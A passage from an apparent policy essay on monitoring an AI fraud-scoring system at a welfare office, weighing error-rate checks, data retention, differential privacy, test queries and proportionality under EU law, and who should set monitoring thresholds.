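An office without sensitive data might guess people's ethnicity from their names or addresses, but this is intrusive and weakens the test. Suppose a fifth of the people it assigned to a minority did not belong to it, and the system's error rate for them was still 5%. A rise to 7% within the minority would look like a rise to 6.6%, and the office would need about 1,260 cases instead of 820 to detect it. Asking people to volunteer their ethnicity avoids guessing, but those who distrust the office may be the least likely to answer.

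### Secrets, and monitoring that turns on people

For most purposes, a monitor needs a system's outputs and people's outcomes, not the system's weights, which weakens suppliers' frequent objection that monitoring would expose their trade secrets. A published error rate may embarrass a supplier, but a competitor could not use it to work out how to build the product. Training data and detailed version histories can have commercial value, so the case for showing them only to an inspector is stronger. The Omnibus protects business secrets when a company under investigation asks to see the AI Office's file, but the office can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

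Police forces have a stronger case for secrecy. If a force published the factors behind a risk score, offenders could learn to avoid them. Error rates are much less risky to publish, though figures for one camera on one afternoon might reveal an operation. Delaying publication and combining figures across cameras and days would usually prevent this, and an inspector with security clearance could examine whatever is withheld.

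More troublingly, records collected to monitor an AI system could be used to monitor people. Fraud investigators might search the random sample for new suspects. Managers might use the log to see which caseworkers most often reject the model's flags, and caseworkers who knew this might start agreeing with the model, which would weaken the human check. A company that logs how its staff use a general-purpose assistant will also learn a lot about the staff.

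The case law on data retention offers limited protection here. Mildebrath and González Vidal explain that authorities may use retained communications data for the purpose that justified keeping it or for a more important one. If courts applied the same rule to a welfare office, police investigating a serious crime might be able to obtain records it kept for fairness checks. The Omnibus sets a stricter rule for the AI Office, which may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. A similar rule would suit a welfare office, although its analysts would sometimes have to ignore evidence of fraud they came across.

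### Learning more from less data

Test queries avoid much of this conflict. The office could run 1,000 invented requests through each version of the scoring software, then change only the claimants' ages and run them again. As with outside tests of chatbots, this would show whether the software treated the same input differently after an update. The test would put no claimant's data at risk, but it would miss drift, because the invented requests would stay the same as the real claimants changed.

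For tests on actual claimants, analysts can publish totals with random noise added instead of individual records. In differential privacy, they choose the noise so that the published figures reveal almost nothing about whether any one person is in the data. Suppose the noise typically moves a count by about three. Among 820 honest claimants, the office would expect 41 flags at a 5% error rate and 57 at 7%, so the noise would do little to hide the difference. In a month with 20 cases and one expected flag, it would swamp the result. This kind of privacy therefore reduces accuracy much more in frequent reports on small groups than in large totals.

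Analysis can also take place where the data already is. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a system in which small language models score a chatbot's answers on the operator's own machines, so no data leaves the building. Each answer gets a weighted average of its scores on criteria such as data protection and transparency, and each criterion has a minimum. When rights compete, the minimums prevent high scores on some criteria from offsetting a low score on another. If equality has a weight of 0.3 and scores 0.4 while everything else scores 0.95, the average is 0.785, but a minimum of 0.6 for equality would still exclude the model.

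The scores are not yet good enough to rely on. On 49 annotated examples, the four models Dussert tested matched the annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. These were very small models running on a laptop, and larger ones may do better. A public body would still need people to check a sample of the scores.

An independent custodian, such as a national statistics office, could hold the sensitive data and return only error rates, so that fraud investigators would not see claimants' ethnicity. But Article 4a's ban on access by other parties may prohibit this. A contractor acting only on the office's instructions might not count as another party, but the article is unclear on this. A statute that names the custodian and gives it a separate legal basis would be safer.

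### Testing one full design

Suppose the welfare office adopts the following scheme:

- **Records:** the software logs the version, cut-off, score and outcome for every request, with the claimant's age band and sex but not ethnicity or health.
- **Sample:** the office checks enough random requests to obtain 20 verified honest cases a month from people over 60 and 20 from younger claimants. It pays on time and checks its existing records later.
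- **Alarm:** each group has a CUSUM with about one false alarm in five years. After an alarm, the office checks 820 new cases from that group over four months, and a second caseworker reviews its flags in the meantime.
- **Updates:** every new version must pass a set of test queries before use.
- **Retention:** the office deletes individual records when the time for an appeal has run out and keeps the totals.
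- **Access:** analysts outside the fraud team and an independent auditor can see the records, and claimants can see their own.
- **Publication:** the office publishes error rates for both age groups every quarter, combining quarters where numbers are small.
- **Expiry:** the scheme lapses after three years unless the legislature renews it.

The proportionality test begins with the aim, and preventing discrimination and wrongful delays in payment is clearly legitimate. The scheme must also be suited to that aim. It can detect a two-point rise but would probably miss a half-point rise for years. González Vidal and Mildebrath report that European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposes new retention laws partly because there is too little evidence that they improve law enforcement. It is fair to demand evidence here too, so the office should also publish how many alarms it had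 and what it found.

Next, the scheme must go no further than necessary. Test queries alone would intrude less but cannot detect drift, so the office needs some checks on actual claimants. These checks do not require delaying payments or logging everyone's ethnicity. If complaints suggested a bias against a minority, a separate study under Article 4a would be less intrusive than collecting ethnicity permanently.

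Striking a fair balance is the hardest part. If the rate of wrongful flags stays the same, the scheme checks about 400 honest people aged over 60 each year: 240 in the routine sample and an average of 164 after false alarms. A permanent sample of 200 a month would check 2,400. But if the rate rises to 7%, the scheme takes about ten months longer than the larger sample to raise the alarm, and around 1,000 more honest people are wrongly flagged. If such a rise happens once in five years, the larger sample would require about 10,000 extra checks over that period to spare 1,000 people a wrongful flag.

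Doing ten checks to avoid one wrongful flag seems reasonable if a check means that an analyst reads a file after the claimant has been paid, while a wrongful flag leaves the claimant without money for weeks. The larger sample may then be fairer, and the office would need a good reason, such as a shortage of trained staff, to choose the smaller one. If each check requires an interview and new documents, the smaller sample is easier to justify.

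### Who should choose the settings

The AI Act leaves most of these choices to the provider, which writes the monitoring plan. The main argument for this is flexibility. In the debate on data retention, the industry bodies Connect Europe and GSMA also want flexibility over technical implementation.

Szpunar's opinion gives a reason not to leave too much to companies. He criticised the Belgian law partly because it let telecoms providers decide, in some circumstances, which data to keep and whether to extend the retention period. He thought this made the law too unclear and left people without sufficient safeguards. An AI provider that chose both the alarm threshold and the retention period for its own product would also have an obvious interest in setting a high threshold.

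Legislatures have more authority to decide between rights, but detailed rules are slow to change. Caputo notes that changing one number, the American limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. A monitoring threshold that took as long to revise could be out of date before it applied. Caputo's dossier would be faster because the public body would set its own thresholds, but it would then be choosing the standard for its own performance.

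Courts can act quickly, as Wang did, and can revise an order as they learn more. But they hear mainly from the parties. The people whose chats OpenAI had to keep were mostly not in court, and those who tried to intervene did not persuade the judge.

These choices should probably be divided. A statute should settle the purpose of monitoring, the longest retention period, who may see the data and the ban on other uses, since these limit people's rights and need not change with every new model. A regulator could then set the smallest rise that a scheme must be able to detect, and how quickly. It should first consult both the equality body and the data protection authority, since consulting only one would tend to favour one right over the other. Claimants' organisations should also have a say in the regulator's decision, because their members would bear both the extra checks and the wrongful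 flags. Providers and public bodies could choose any statistical method that an independent auditor confirmed was good enough.
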